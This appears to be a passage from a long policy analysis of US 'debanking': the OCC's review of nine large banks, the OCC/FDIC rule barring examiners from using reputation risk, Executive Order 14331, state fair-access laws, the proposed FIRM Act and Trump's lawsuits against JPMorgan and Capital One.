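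Some cases have no obvious connection with a regulator. WePay, a payment company that JPMorgan had bought, closed the account of a merchant who sold "MAGA" merchandise, and its screening system flagged phrases such as "America First", according to Townhall's *The Debanking Scandal Started in Washington, Not Wall Street* (2026). JPMorgan told CBS News that WePay's processes had not met its expectations, that it had corrected them and that the business no longer operates. PNC refused a credit line to a media company because an owner's foundation had given money to Christian conservative groups. The OCC also found that some banks had turned away Democratic-leaning organizations, according to CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says*.

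Other cases do involve Washington. Townhall, a conservative outlet, reads the report as proof that regulators, not banks, were to blame. In one of its examples, a review of a possible firearms client, Wells Fargo wrote that under the Biden administration banks could face "greater supervisory pressure" to stop lending to the industry. This is rare written evidence that a bank considered its supervisor's likely attitude before deciding about a customer. But Wells Fargo was making a forecast, and the quoted words do not show that an examiner had said anything to it about guns. They are better evidence that the bank was guessing than that it was following instructions.

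In the second example, a bank dropped private-prison companies, citing "changing policymaker attitudes", then tried to win one of them back a few months into the Trump administration. The quick reversal suggests that politics, rather than a moral objection to private prisons, drove the decision. But "policymaker" could mean members of Congress and city councils as well as bank supervisors. The new administration also wanted more space to detain immigrants, which may have made prison companies better customers.

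The OCC described outside pressure on the banks from congressional oversight, shareholder resolutions, activist campaigns and scrutiny by state and local officials, but it did not list federal bank supervisors. It said that such pressure can snowball because a bank does not want to look out of step with its peers.

Two other findings help separate the causes. Restrictions may have fallen harder on small businesses, while banks made exceptions to keep lucrative customers. That fits a bank that weighs income against trouble from activists, examiners or compliance costs. It fits poorly with strong convictions, since a bank that objected to tobacco on principle would object to large tobacco companies too. The OCC also credited state fair-access laws, such as Florida's, with prompting many banks in 2023 and 2024 to replace their bans on industries with closer review. If the OCC is right, many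 of the banks' policies changed under official pressure in the opposite direction. But Florida applied that pressure through a published law, so the change is weak evidence of how banks respond to a private remark.

The evidence points to different causes in different industries. The banks' climate policies and public campaigns explain most of what the OCC found about coal and Arctic oil. FDIC officials did press banks to drop payday lenders. For firearms and digital assets, banks had their own reasons but also had reason to fear their supervisors, and nobody has shown which mattered more.

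### Why complaints cannot settle it

The OCC searched nearly 100,000 complaints from its own database and other sources for possible cases of debanking, so that figure does not measure how common debanking is. Cato Institute's *What the OCC’s Debanking Report Shows—and Leaves Unanswered* counts only about 13 suspected cases of political or religious debanking in the OCC's final report. Dividing 13 by 100,000 would not give a meaningful rate either, because the OCC said that its list was not comprehensive.

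Complaints are weak evidence of cause for a more basic reason, which is that customers can report only what they know. The OCC found that banks' closure letters often explained very little. The Cato Institute points to a well-known case of alleged religious debanking in which the ministry also ran a debt-collection agency in Uganda, which might worry a bank for reasons unrelated to religion. A count of complaints that allege a political or religious motive can therefore include customers who guessed wrong and miss customers who never suspected such a motive. A count of complaints that blame regulators would probably miss most of the cases critics care about, because examiners' role in them is secret.

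The OCC admitted that it "was unable to quantify" the full extent of debanking at the nine banks, and it warned that the number of examples from a bank did not show how common the problem was there. Comptroller Jonathan Gould was less cautious, saying the report provided "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had "denied, debanked and discriminated against" customers, as quoted in Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The examples may well prove that this happened, but they do not show that it happened often. Consumer advocates still say there is little evidence of a widespread problem, according to Business Standard's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator*.

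### The OCC as judge of its own past

The OCC supervised all nine banks for the whole period it reviewed, so if its examiners had pressed a bank to drop a customer, it was investigating the result of its own conduct. In a news release about its new policies, the OCC (2025) conceded that reputation risk was "one of the tools previously used by regulators to drive debanking". Yet the Cato Institute complains that the OCC's final report left the government's role largely unexplored. The OCC acknowledged that regulators had required banks to manage reputation risk, but mainly when discussing the repeal of that requirement, and it did not establish how the requirement had shaped the decisions it criticized.

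Digital assets show how hard it is to tell whether regulators or banks caused the closures. The OCC listed digital assets among the industries that banks had restricted. But it had itself required banks to get its written non-objection for some crypto activities, which gave bank managers reason to think it was uneasy about the whole industry.

The OCC's leaders took office after most of the conduct in question and had strong political reasons to expose what examiners had done under President Biden, so a wish to protect the agency doesn't fully explain their focus on the banks. They also had other reasons for that focus. Trump has accused JPMorgan and Bank of America of rejecting his business, and both banks deny that they did so on ideological grounds. Gould wants to consider further changes to how the OCC regulates the largest banks, and a report that mostly blamed his own agency would have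 given him a weaker argument for those changes.

The banks also have a stake in the answer. In response to the report, JPMorgan said that years of regulators second-guessing its decisions had contributed to "a culture of caution across the banking industry". That is plausible, but a bank that wanted to share the blame would say the same. Most of the other banks said less. To accuse a particular examiner, a bank would have had to complain to the examiner's employer. The OCC warned that its conclusions depended on how complete the banks' answers were and on whether the banks had recorded their reasons at the time.

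Many of the bank documents are still better evidence than anything the banks or the OCC say now, because bank staff wrote them before the review and had no reason to expect that a future Comptroller would publish them. The OCC's review is good evidence of what staff wrote about their customers but poor evidence of how far regulators influenced the banks, because the OCC took its examples from the banks' files and included none from its own.

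Somebody independent of the OCC's examiners could get a better answer by taking a random sample of closures and reading both the bank's and the OCC's files on each one. The OCC should still have examination reports, letters and emails from the same years. If an examiner had raised firearms with Wells Fargo before the bank's reviewer predicted "supervisory pressure", those records might show it. Finding no such record would not rule out a conversation, but it would make it more likely that the bank was guessing.

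## Does removing reputation risk from examinations end the pressure?

FDIC officials' written objections to payday lenders relied mainly on reputation risk. The federal banking agencies have since stopped examining banks for reputation risk, and two of them have adopted a rule against using it. Whether this ends the pressure depends on whether examiners needed that argument or could make the same objections on other grounds.

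### How reputation became a kind of risk

For most of their history, bank regulators managed without the concept of reputation risk. In the late 1980s and the 1990s they reorganized examinations around types of risk, and in 1995 the OCC began a program it called "supervision by risk". The OCC and FDIC list the program's nine types in the Federal Register (2026): credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, foreign exchange, transaction, compliance, strategic and reputation risk. An examiner can estimate most of the financial risks from a bank's books, but to assess reputation risk he has to guess what the public will think.

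In November 1995 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to rate how well banks managed six types of risk, including reputation risk. It defined this as the potential that negative publicity about a bank's practices, "whether true or not", would drive away customers, reduce revenue or lead to expensive lawsuits. The FDIC added the term to its manuals in the same decade.

Julie Hill's *Regulating Bank Reputation Risk* (2020) surveys how regulators had used the idea and finds that they had come to say reputation risk was present in everything a bank did. A bank could incur it without doing anything wrong, through a false rumor or a customer's unrelated conduct. The OCC's handbook for large banks listed regulators among the people whose opinion of a bank mattered, so on that reading an examiner who disliked a customer could cite his own dislike as evidence of the risk.

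Hill found that regulators usually mentioned reputation as a side issue. In 2001, for example, the Federal Reserve ordered U.S. Trust to check its customers more carefully, partly to control "reputational and legal risks". But the Bank Secrecy Act already applied to the bank, so the Fed had ample authority to act without mentioning reputation. In fewer cases, reputation was the regulator's main ground for acting. Hill's examples of these cases concern payday lending, gun advocacy and loans to oil and gas companies, all of which are politically disputed.

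The OCC's figures fit her account. Since 2016, about 1 percent of its matters requiring attention (MRAs) have listed reputation as the primary concern and about 16 percent as a secondary one. The combined share jumped from under 3 percent in 2016 to 25 percent in 2017, which may only reflect a change in how examiners filled in their records. The Federal Reserve's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026) gives lower figures, such as 1.5 percent for state-chartered member banks. But the Federal Reserve describes adding up ten yearly percentages to get them, so they aren't comparable with the OCC's. Neither agency's figures include spoken remarks.

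### How the agencies dropped it

The OCC was the first to act, announcing on March 20, 2025, that it would remove reputation risk from its handbooks and guidance. The FDIC also stopped examining for it early that year. The Federal Reserve followed on June 23, promising to train its examiners in the change, and the credit union regulator followed in September.

A new agency head could reverse these policy changes with another announcement. The OCC and FDIC proposed a binding rule in October 2025, two months after President Trump issued an executive order on debanking. They adopted it with small changes on April 7, 2026, and it took effect on June 9. A week earlier, the three banking agencies had also removed references to reputation risk from their joint documents, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk* (2026).

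The Federal Reserve proposed a rule of its own on February 23, 2026. In the announcement (Federal Reserve, 2026), Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said it had heard "troubling cases of debanking" in which supervisors used reputation to press banks. The Federal Reserve took comments until April 27, and *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) described the proposal that month as on track to be finalized. Until a final version takes effect, the Federal Reserve's examiners work under the June 2025 policy.

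### What the OCC and FDIC rule forbids

The rule defines reputation risk as the risk that something a bank does or fails to do will hurt its public image for reasons not "clearly and directly related" to its financial or operational condition. The ban also applies if an examiner calls the same worry "brand risk". Examiners may still act if people hear that a bank is short of cash or that hackers have shut down its payment system, because these concern its finances and operations, but not if people are angry that the bank lends to a gun maker.

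The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), a summary for bankers, describes the excluded reasons as "unrelated to" the bank's condition. That would be a narrower ban than the one in the rule. The chance that a boycott will eventually reduce a bank's deposits has some relation to its finances, though not a clear and direct one. The rule's own wording binds examiners, and it covers that case.

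Examiners may not criticize a bank "formally or informally" or take adverse action against it because of reputation risk. Adverse action includes any negative feedback, a lower rating, a refused application, a condition on an approval, a higher capital requirement, and different treatment from similar banks. In their explanation, the agencies add that spoken feedback counts, as does anything an employee calls informal or preliminary, so on paper the ban covers moral suasion.

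Examiners may not "require, instruct, or encourage" a bank to refuse or drop a customer, or change the terms it offers, because of reputation risk. They also may not use reputation risk to push a bank to accept a customer. A separate clause bars them from encouraging a bank to close an account because of the customer's political, social, cultural or religious views or protected speech.

The same clause protects lawful businesses that are politically disfavored, but only if an examiner objects "solely" because of the business. Some commenters on the proposal wanted the agencies to delete "solely", fearing that an examiner could act partly out of dislike as long as he also had another reason. The agencies kept the word so that supervisors could still discourage an activity that is both unpopular and financially dangerous. They promised to consider whether decisions with mixed motives violate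 the rule's "anti-evasion provisions", although the rule has no clause by that name.

The word weakens the rule less than it could, because it appears only in that clause. Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Finalize Rule Removing Reputation Risk From Most Supervisory Actions* tells bankers that examiners may not cite reputation risk as the "sole justification" for a downgrade. The rule is stricter, because its general bans on criticism and on encouraging closures do not contain the word. The Federal Reserve's proposal omits it.

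Another clause forbids any supervisory action "designed to" punish or discourage lawful political or religious activity. It also forbids action designed to punish or discourage, "for political reasons", a lawful business that anyone at the agency dislikes. One commenter warned that intent is hard to prove, and another wanted the ban to cover any action with such an effect, whatever its purpose. The agencies refused, saying that examiners must be able to tell a bank it has lent too much to one industry, even though this may discourage further loans to that industry.

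They did list three things they would treat as signs of a bad motive: a poorly supported justification, unexplained differences in the treatment of similar parties, and an action so severe that it effectively shuts a group out of banking. The third would be useful in a dispute over crypto. A supervisor worried about a bank like Silvergate, which took most of its deposits from crypto companies, could ask it to limit the share of its deposits that came from them. If the supervisor instead wanted every crypto company's payroll account closed, the severity of that demand would count as evidence of a bad motive.

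The agencies admit that supervision under the Bank Secrecy Act, an anti-money-laundering law, is so broad that it could "indirectly address reputation risk", and they say examiners may not use it as a pretext. But this prohibition appears only in their explanation of the rule, and the rule's text says that nothing in it restricts their authority to enforce the act. The FDIC supervisor in Atlanta who warned a bank about a payday lending arrangement in 2014 could no longer mention reputation, but his threat of in-depth money-laundering reviews would probably have been enough on its own.

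### Whether reputation ratings predicted bank failures

The agencies defend the rule partly with statistics. OCC examiners used to rate each bank's exposure to every type of risk, separately from its CAMELS grades. The agency built models to forecast bank failure from those ratings, the CAMELS grades and banks' financial reports. Among banks with the same CAMELS grades and similar finances, those with worse ratings for reputation risk were no more likely to fail, according to the models. MRAs that mentioned reputation did not help to predict failure either. Ratings of basic financial risks did help, even after the models took CAMELS into account.

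This is good evidence that supervisors can spot failing banks without the category, but weaker evidence that the category was useless. An examiner's warning that led a bank to prevent a scandal would not predict a failure, because the warning had worked. CAMELS also includes a grade for management, which may already reflect an examiner's worry about scandal. And a bank can lose a lot of money without failing. The OCC concedes in the Federal Register that no analysis "could completely assuage such concerns", and its published account omits the number of failures the models covered.

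The OCC also ran its examiners' writing through software that scores text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more subjective language. MRAs that mentioned reputation averaged 0.43, and the others averaged 0.33. The software scores only wording, so the difference may only reflect people using opinionated language when they write about opinions. It cannot show that examiners judged unfairly or that politics influenced them.

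The agencies offer little new evidence of how often examiners misused reputation risk. They cite congressional staff reports and research on loans by Sachdeva and his colleagues, and the OCC's cost analysis refers to "isolated episodes" in which regulators "allegedly" pressed banks. Commenters objected that the agencies had not shown that reputation risk caused debanking. The agencies answered that the potential for misuse was reason enough to remove it. That is a defensible reason to drop a tool that does little good, but it is still unclear how much will change without it.

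### The objection that bad publicity costs banks money

Opponents of the rule argue that a damaged reputation can ruin a bank, and some cited the failures of spring 2023. The agencies replied that depositors fled those banks because they had lost confidence in their finances, which the definition expressly lets examiners consider. The agencies are right about Silicon Valley Bank. When they adopted the rule, Travis Hill, now the FDIC's chairman, acknowledged that many institutions had failed "due to a loss of confidence", according to Mondaq's *FDIC, OCC Adopt Debanking Final Rule*, but said that considering reputation separately from the usual financial risks added little to safety.

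The agencies are also right partly by definition, because they classify a loss of deposits caused by bad publicity as liquidity risk. Julie Hill, who wants regulators to stop using reputation risk as a category, accepts that publicity alone can be costly. In 2014, customers of a small bank in rural China withdrew their money for three days after a rumor that it had turned away someone asking for 200,000 yuan. Bankers and officials called the rumor false. In 2017, Seattle's city council voted 9–0 to end the city's relationship with Wells Fargo because the bank was helping to finance the Dakota Access oil pipeline.

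The rule would treat those two cases differently. The Chinese rumor was about whether the bank could pay, so an American examiner could respond to a similar rumor. Seattle objected to the bank's choice of borrower, so an examiner could not urge the bank to stop financing the pipeline, although he could presumably ask whether it had enough cash if other cities left too. This distinction is sensible because a supervisor can prepare a bank for a loss without telling it whom to serve, and he has no special skill in predicting public opinion. As Hill points out, the people building the pipeline may have welcomed the loan that offended Seattle.

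Other commenters feared that examiners would lose an early warning of fraud and predatory practices. Wells Fargo's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the bank's applications for new checking accounts later fell 40 percent year over year. But opening those accounts was illegal, so regulators could punish the bank without citing reputation risk. The agencies say their rules against fraud and discrimination remain in force, which answers most of this objection. The objection is harder to answer for harsh practices that break no law. Some officials used reputation risk to deal with these practices, and critics want to stop them from doing so.

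### Could an examiner reach the same result another way?

The three episodes that critics rely on suggest that a ban would have helped some customers much more than others.

Removing reputation risk would have helped most in the Chicago payday lending case of 2012 and 2013, where the FDIC supervisor relied mainly on the bank's reputation. Without that argument, he would have had little to say to a bank that wanted to keep the lender as a customer. But an unusually high share of the lender's debits were returned, and a determined official could have called that an operational or compliance problem.

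The ban would have helped the banks that made tax refund loans less. The FDIC's letters cited legal and other risks as well as reputation, and the IRS's change of policy in August 2010 gave the FDIC an argument about credit risk too. The emails show that officials chose the result first, which the clause on intent is meant to forbid. But the clause forbids discouraging a lawful business "for political reasons", and these officials thought the loans hurt poor customers. They would have called their pressure on the banks consumer protection, and many people would have agreed.

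The crypto pause letters are the best test, because the FDIC had already promised in 2019 not to recommend closing an account solely over reputation risk. Three years later it began sending the letters, which it could justify by citing the risk of confusing customers, without mentioning reputation. Under the new rule, a pause letter would probably count as adverse action because it imposes an extra approval requirement. It would still be legal unless someone could show that the FDIC had acted on reputation risk or for political reasons.

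The OCC's expectations support the same doubt. It says that criticisms mentioning reputation "almost always involved other risk issues as well", so the rule may not reduce the number of MRAs. The share of MRAs that mentioned reputation fell from 15 percent in 2024 to 2 percent in 2025 and to zero in early 2026. This shows that examiners stopped using the word, but not whether they stopped objecting to the same customers. Testing that would require comparing their criticisms before and after the change by the customer's type of business, and neither agency has published such a comparison.

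### Who enforces a ban on private remarks?

The agencies enforce the rule against themselves. The rule sets no penalty for examiners who break it and does not require them to keep a record of what they tell banks. Commenters suggested that banks should report every account they close, or tell customers why, and the agencies answered that this was outside the scope of a rule about regulators. They referred people who wanted a way to complain to their websites, which take complaints about banks. A customer who does not know that an examiner was involved can only complain about the bank.

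If a bank has something in writing, it could cite the rule in an appeal against an MRA or a lower rating, or in court against a formal order. Its position is much weaker after a conversation. The agencies assured one commenter that examiners may still hold "constructive conversations" about business strategy and customer relationships, as long as they avoid criticism based on reputation. An examiner who remarks that he would not want a certain customer on his own books has given no reason, so the bank would have to prove that his reason was reputation.

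That was the remark in the invented case of the fireworks dealer. The April rule does not cover his bank, because it belongs to the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve's proposal would forbid examiners to encourage a bank to drop a business that is politically disfavored and that they think presents reputation risk. But the proposal does not define adverse action or mention spoken feedback, and it keeps the 1995 definition of reputation risk without adding that the label is irrelevant. The Federal Reserve does promise training and internal controls to check that its staff comply.

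The rule leaves a larger gap at the state level. It binds only the OCC and FDIC, but states also supervise the banks they charter. Maria Vullo, who cited reputational risk in her letters about the NRA, was a state regulator.

A rule can do some good even without an outside enforcer. Most examiners presumably follow their agency's rules, and a bank president can now reply to an examiner who cites reputation risk that the rule prohibits it. Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk* (2026) calls the rule "a regulatory backstop" for banks that serve industries examiners used to press them about. If bank managers believe the change will last, it may also reduce the guessing that leads banks to drop customers before an examiner has said anything.

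### Repeal, and the bill in Congress

The OCC and FDIC adopted the rule under their general powers, and the agencies' future leaders can repeal it by the same procedure. The agencies took a little over seven months from publishing the proposal to putting the rule into effect. A later administration would have to publish its own proposal, take comments and explain why it rejected the finding that reputation ratings do not predict failure. That is slower and more public than withdrawing a bulletin, but a president's appointees could do it well within one term. A banker deciding whether to make a ten-year loan to a gun maker has to consider the examiners of the next two administrations as well as this one.

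Supporters of the change therefore want Congress to act. The Financial Integrity and Regulation Management (FIRM) Act would forbid federal banking regulators from using reputation risk as a reason to deny services to lawful businesses or individuals, according to LEX 18's *Barr pushes legislation aimed at ending ‘de-banking’*. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky has introduced it in the House, and Senator Tim Scott sponsors it in the Senate. The Senate had not passed it by August 12, 2026, when the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Supporting Financial Integrity and Regulation Management (FIRM) Act* urged Majority Leader John Thune to do so.

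A statute would survive a change of administration, and it could cover the Federal Reserve before the Board issues its own rule. But even if Congress or the agencies barred examiners from citing reputation risk, examiners could still object to the same customers on other grounds.

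## Is supervisory pressure on banks that close accounts the same abuse in reverse?

While federal agencies were telling examiners to stop discouraging banks from serving lawful customers, they also began pressing banks to keep or take back customers the banks might prefer to refuse. Supporters see this pressure as the remedy for debanking. Critics reply that officials are still using their power over banks to influence whom banks serve, and have only changed which customers they favor.

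### What the president ordered

President Trump set out the policy in *Executive Order 14331* on August 7, 2025. He blamed regulators for pushing banks to drop lawful businesses, citing Operation Choke Point as an example, and blamed banks for turning people away because of their politics, religion or line of business.

The order defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" broadly. A bank commits it by refusing or restricting a service, or offering worse terms, because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of a customer's lawful business that the bank "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". The definition also covers applicants, and it includes conduct that breaks no law.

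Trump gave regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk from their manuals, a change the OCC and FDIC later made a rule. Regulators also had 120 days to find banks with "past or current, formal or informal" policies that encouraged debanking, and to impose fines, consent decrees or other discipline on any that had broken the law. The OCC's review of nine large banks was part of this effort. Regulators also had to search their complaint files for religious discrimination. If they could not get a bank to comply, they were to refer the case to the Attorney General for a possible lawsuit.

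These penalties apply to much less conduct than the definition covers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by religion, but it does not mention politics or cover ordinary checking accounts. Regulators could punish a bank for refusing a loan to a church because of its faith, but they would struggle to find a federal law against closing a gun maker's checking account. To influence a decision like that, they have to rely mostly on their discretion over other things the bank wants.

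### How the agencies are carrying it out

In September 2025 the OCC told banks that their record on debanking could affect their plans to expand. The OCC's *Licensing and Community Reinvestment Act* (Bulletin 2025-22, 2025) applies to requests to open branches, merge with another bank, change owners or appoint senior executives, among others. The OCC considers both a bank's past conduct and its current policies. It may also count debanking against a bank when it grades the bank under the Community Reinvestment Act. That grade reflects whether the bank meets the credit needs of its whole community, and regulators consider it when the bank wants to grow.

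The OCC promised to decide "case by case" and to expect less of small banks. It did not explain how much a closed account would count, how far back it would look or how a bank could clear its record.

Outsiders can also use the bulletin. The public can usually comment on a bank's application, as Mondaq's *Debanking Developments* points out, so a former customer can raise a grievance while the bank is seeking the OCC's approval. The law blog Financial Services Perspectives (2025) warns that past allegations could affect an application, although good policies may help the bank answer them. Suppose a bank reports a money transmitter to the Treasury for suspicious transfers and closes his account. When the bank later applies to merge, he writes to the OCC that it dropped him because it disliked his politics. The bank can show the OCC its files, but it is not allowed to tell the public about the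 report, so outsiders cannot judge whether the OCC treated the complaint fairly.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which guarantees part of many bank loans to small firms, moved faster. On August 26, 2025, it wrote to more than 5,000 lenders and gave them until December 5 to identify any debanking policies and make amends to affected customers, according to a Mondaq article. Trump's order had limited the search for such customers to cases in which a lender had broken the SBA's lending rules. But the SBA told lenders to review all their account closures and loan denials for political or religious motives, without saying how many years to cover, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Opens ‘Debanking’ Probe Even as Employees Remain Sidelined*. A trade group for credit unions asked the SBA to clarify. In October the agency released a shorter form for community banks, which their trade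 group had requested, according to ICBA's *OCC Releases Findings on Large Bank Debanking Activities*.

On October 14, 2026, the day the OCC published its final report on the nine banks, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced that it would investigate them and others. According to Legal 500's *CFPB Announces New Initiative Targeting Debanking Practices At Large Financial Institutions* (2026), the bureau may look for discrimination in lending, failure to send notices to people refused credit, and "unfair, deceptive, or abusive" practices. The announcement created no new legal duties. Jon Hill (2026), in *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*, notes that the initiative could conflict with the limits of the bureau's authority and with its promise to avoid "novel legal theories". The bureau would probably need such a theory to punish a bank for closing a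 checking account over politics. In 2023 a federal court in Texas rejected the bureau's claim that its power over unfair practices extends to discrimination.

Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, has subpoenaed banks for records and account-closure data, as Ni (2026) reports in *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking*. Her office acted without a referral from the OCC and is considering using the 1989 bank fraud law, according to The Insider, a Russian news site summarizing a Wall Street Journal report. Prosecutors used the same law in Operation Choke Point against banks that kept suspicious customers, and they may now use it to punish banks for closing the accounts of unpopular customers.

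*Jan. 6 debanking probe once floated as way to pad anti-weaponization fund* (Perez, 2026) reports that the investigation covers as many as ten banks. Citing unnamed people, it also reports that allies of the president suggested using any settlements to compensate Trump supporters who suffered financially for their part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Pirro said her investigation had nothing to do with such a fund and began nine months before anyone discussed one. Even if the report is right, the allies' suggestion doesn't show why prosecutors issued the subpoenas.

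The OCC is considering going further with a rule to stop banks from discriminating over political or religious beliefs, according to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities”* (2026). It issued a fair-access rule in the last weeks of Trump's first term, but the Biden administration put it on hold, as Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) recounts.

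One measure helps customers without threatening banks. According to the National Law Review, the OCC and other agencies clarified in September 2026 that a bank may usually discuss the underlying transactions with a customer it has reported as suspicious, as long as it does not reveal the report. A customer with an innocent explanation for odd cash deposits may now get a chance to give it.

### State fair-access laws

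Florida, Tennessee and Idaho have passed fair-access laws, and other states are considering similar bills, according to Mondaq's *Federal And State Efforts Intensify Focus On 'Debanking'*. Florida's law, first passed in 2023, makes it an "unsafe and unsound practice" for a bank to deny service because of a customer's political opinions or religion, or because of any standard that is not quantitative, impartial and tied to risk. Banks must certify every year that they comply, and a customer who suspects a violation can complain to the state regulator.

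A bank that turns away a solvent customer over politics loses some income but seldom endangers its depositors. Florida has therefore used the language of bank safety for a different purpose, much as examiners did when they cited reputation risk. But the legislature did so openly, in a statute that voters can read and a court can interpret.

A national bank may have to follow several such laws at once, and some state rules may conflict with federal ones. Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026) reports that banks have asked Congress to override the state laws, but that states keep proposing more. Comptroller Jonathan Gould defends the principle that federal law overrides state attempts to regulate national banks, yet his agency's final report credits laws like Florida's with persuading banks to relax their policies.

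### The president's own lawsuits

Trump is also suing two of the banks his administration supervises. In January 2026 he sued JPMorgan and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, for at least $5 billion, claiming that the bank closed his accounts for political reasons and put him on a blacklist that other banks use. The next month, JPMorgan acknowledged that it had told him in February 2021 that it would close certain accounts. According to The Independent's *JPMorgan concedes it closed Trump's accounts after Jan. 6 attack*, the bank suggested at the time that he "find a more suitable institution". The bank denies closing accounts for political reasons.

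On September 30, 2026, a federal judge in Florida sent the case to New York at the bank's request. The judge agreed that Trump had "fraudulently joined" Dimon, a legal term for suing someone without a viable claim in order to keep a case in a preferred court (Atkins, 2026, *Chase Gets Trump's $5B Fla. Debanking Case Sent To NY*). The court has not yet decided whether JPMorgan did anything wrong.

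The Trump Organization and Eric Trump, the president's son, had already sued Capital One in March 2025 over more than 300 closed accounts. Judge Roy Altman, whom Trump appointed, dismissed the complaint a year later as "deficient". He let the Trump Organization seek evidence from the bank and refile, because it had done "just enough" to suggest a political motive, according to Mint's *Trump Suit Against Capital One Dismissed But Can Be Refiled*. By September the court had dismissed two versions. Capital One says it closed the accounts after an internal money-laundering review, although it has not accused Trump or his companies of laundering money. The Trump Organization calls that explanation a pretext.

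Any customer may sue his bank, and a public court case is a much fairer way to settle a dispute than a private call from an examiner. Banks also have a strong defense, because their contracts usually let them close accounts at will. But this plaintiff appointed the Comptroller who supervises both banks. Legal experts and industry sources interviewed for *Capital One and JPMorgan bet that fighting Trump may be safer* (Anand and Stempel, 2026) thought that settling might be riskier than fighting, since other former customers could then demand money too. Todd Zywicki, a law professor who has worked with Trump's transition team, added that "we don't know what the Trump family might demand". The banks' decision to fight shows that the new pressure does not always work, at least against companies that can afford the best lawyers.

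### The administration's case

The administration can point to a 2010 law in which Congress charged the OCC with assuring "fair access to financial services" and fair treatment of customers, alongside the safety and soundness of banks. The Treasury OIG (2026), the inspector general for the OCC's parent department, includes both aims when it describes the OCC's mission. Gould says fair access "is not a mantra – it is a mandate", as quoted in Pathway's *Conservative, Christian groups were among those cited as ‘reputational risks’ by banks* (2026). On this view, an OCC official who asks why a bank dropped a lawful customer is doing a job Congress assigned, whereas the FDIC official who objected to payday lenders had to present his objection as a concern about the bank's safety.

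Supporters add that the policy is public and protects everyone. The OCC's examples came from both political sides. Losing an account can also hurt people who have no part in the dispute. The Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, says the Ugandan employees of a Christian charity had to wait for their pay after Bank of America closed the charity's accounts. Gould wants banks to judge each customer by objective measures of risk, but he does not claim that they must accept every customer.

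The mandate is a good answer to the charge that the OCC has no role in this field, but Congress gave the duty to the OCC, not to the banks, and did not define fair access or say what banks must do to provide it. Gould nevertheless says that banks must provide fair access whatever their shareholders' advisers recommend, according to American Banker's *Gould focuses on OCC role in debanking fracas*. A published rule would make such an obligation much clearer, and banks could challenge the rule in court.

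### The critics' case, and bankers who dislike both regimes

Critics object first to the word "politicized", which can be read as broadly as "reputation". If a bank refuses to lend to a coal mine because it expects the mine's customers to switch to gas before the loan comes due, that is an ordinary credit decision. If it refuses because its directors think coal does too much harm, they may have acted "for political reasons", although they might call their reasons moral or scientific. If it refuses because it expects other customers to leave in protest, it fears a real loss caused by other people's politics. One memo could easily contain all three reasons, and the examiner would have to decide which one counted.

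The uncertainty matters because refusing customers is part of a bank's work. The OCC cautioned in its final report that even restrictions based on a bank's limited expertise or staff might raise concerns if they shut out whole groups of smaller businesses or lack a sound financial reason. A small bank that refuses all payment processors because it cannot monitor thousands of merchants has a sensible policy, and Four Oaks would have done better to adopt it. If such a bank keeps a dishonest processor because it fears a debanking complaint, the victims will be the people whose accounts the processor's merchants debit.

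The look-back also raises a fairness problem. Trump wrote in his order that regulators had pushed banks to drop lawful customers, and then told regulators to find and punish banks that had dropped them. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation* describes banks as at risk of "facing future repercussions from the same regulators" for following today's rules. A bank that closed an account in 2022 because it feared its examiner now has to explain the closure to the examiner's agency.

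Some bankers dislike both kinds of pressure. At a conference in November 2025, Gould said that banks "feel put between a rock and a hard place" over money laundering, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Gould outlines OCC’s review of ‘debanking’* (2025). They may be penalized for lax controls if they keep a risky customer, or accused of bias if they close the account. The OCC is considering guidance on how strictly banks must apply these controls to certain customers. Some of the order's supporters want similar changes. In its *RECAP* (2025), the America First Policy Institute, which favors writing the order into law, also blames outdated money-laundering rules for forcing banks to close accounts over innocent transactions.

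### The old and new pressure compared

| | Pressure to drop customers | Pressure to keep them |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Bank safety, often through reputation risk; the 1989 bank fraud law | The OCC's fair-access duty; the ban on religious discrimination in lending; perhaps the 1989 law |
| Publicity | Mostly confidential letters, ratings and remarks | Published order, bulletin and reports, but confidential dealings with each bank |
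| Standard | Possible harm to the bank's reputation | Whether the bank acted "for political reasons" |
| Leverage | Ratings, approvals and fear of investigation | Approvals, community lending grades, SBA guarantees and fear of investigation |
| Who can appeal | A bank with a written finding; not the customer | A bank with a written refusal; not the customer |

The two kinds of pressure are most alike in the leverage regulators hold over banks' acquisitions. The FDIC appeared to use the right to buy failing banks as a bargaining chip over tax refund loans, and the OCC can now make a merger easier or harder depending on how a bank has treated lawful customers. Three large banks announced purchases of other banks in 2025, ABA Banking Journal reports, and one of them, PNC, was among the nine that the OCC was reviewing. This does not show that the review affected PNC's deal, but a bank pursuing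 a merger while under review has strong reason to avoid an argument with the OCC.

The results so far also look familiar, since all nine banks adopted or revised fair-access policies even though the OCC had not found that any of them broke the law. According to the National Law Review, the OCC still complained that few had admitted past debanking or compensated affected customers. Banks may have had other reasons to change, including the state laws, but the OCC is asking for more than it has shown the law requires.

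The biggest difference is that the order and the bulletin are public, so critics can quote them in court or in Congress. Bank of America told investors in 2025 that it was responding to "demands and requests" about fair access, Banking Dive reported, whereas a bank that received an FDIC pause letter had to keep it secret. But banks often discuss an application with the regulator's staff before filing it. If an official hinted in such a meeting that the bank should first take back a certain customer, outsiders would learn no more about it than they learned about the pause letters at the time.

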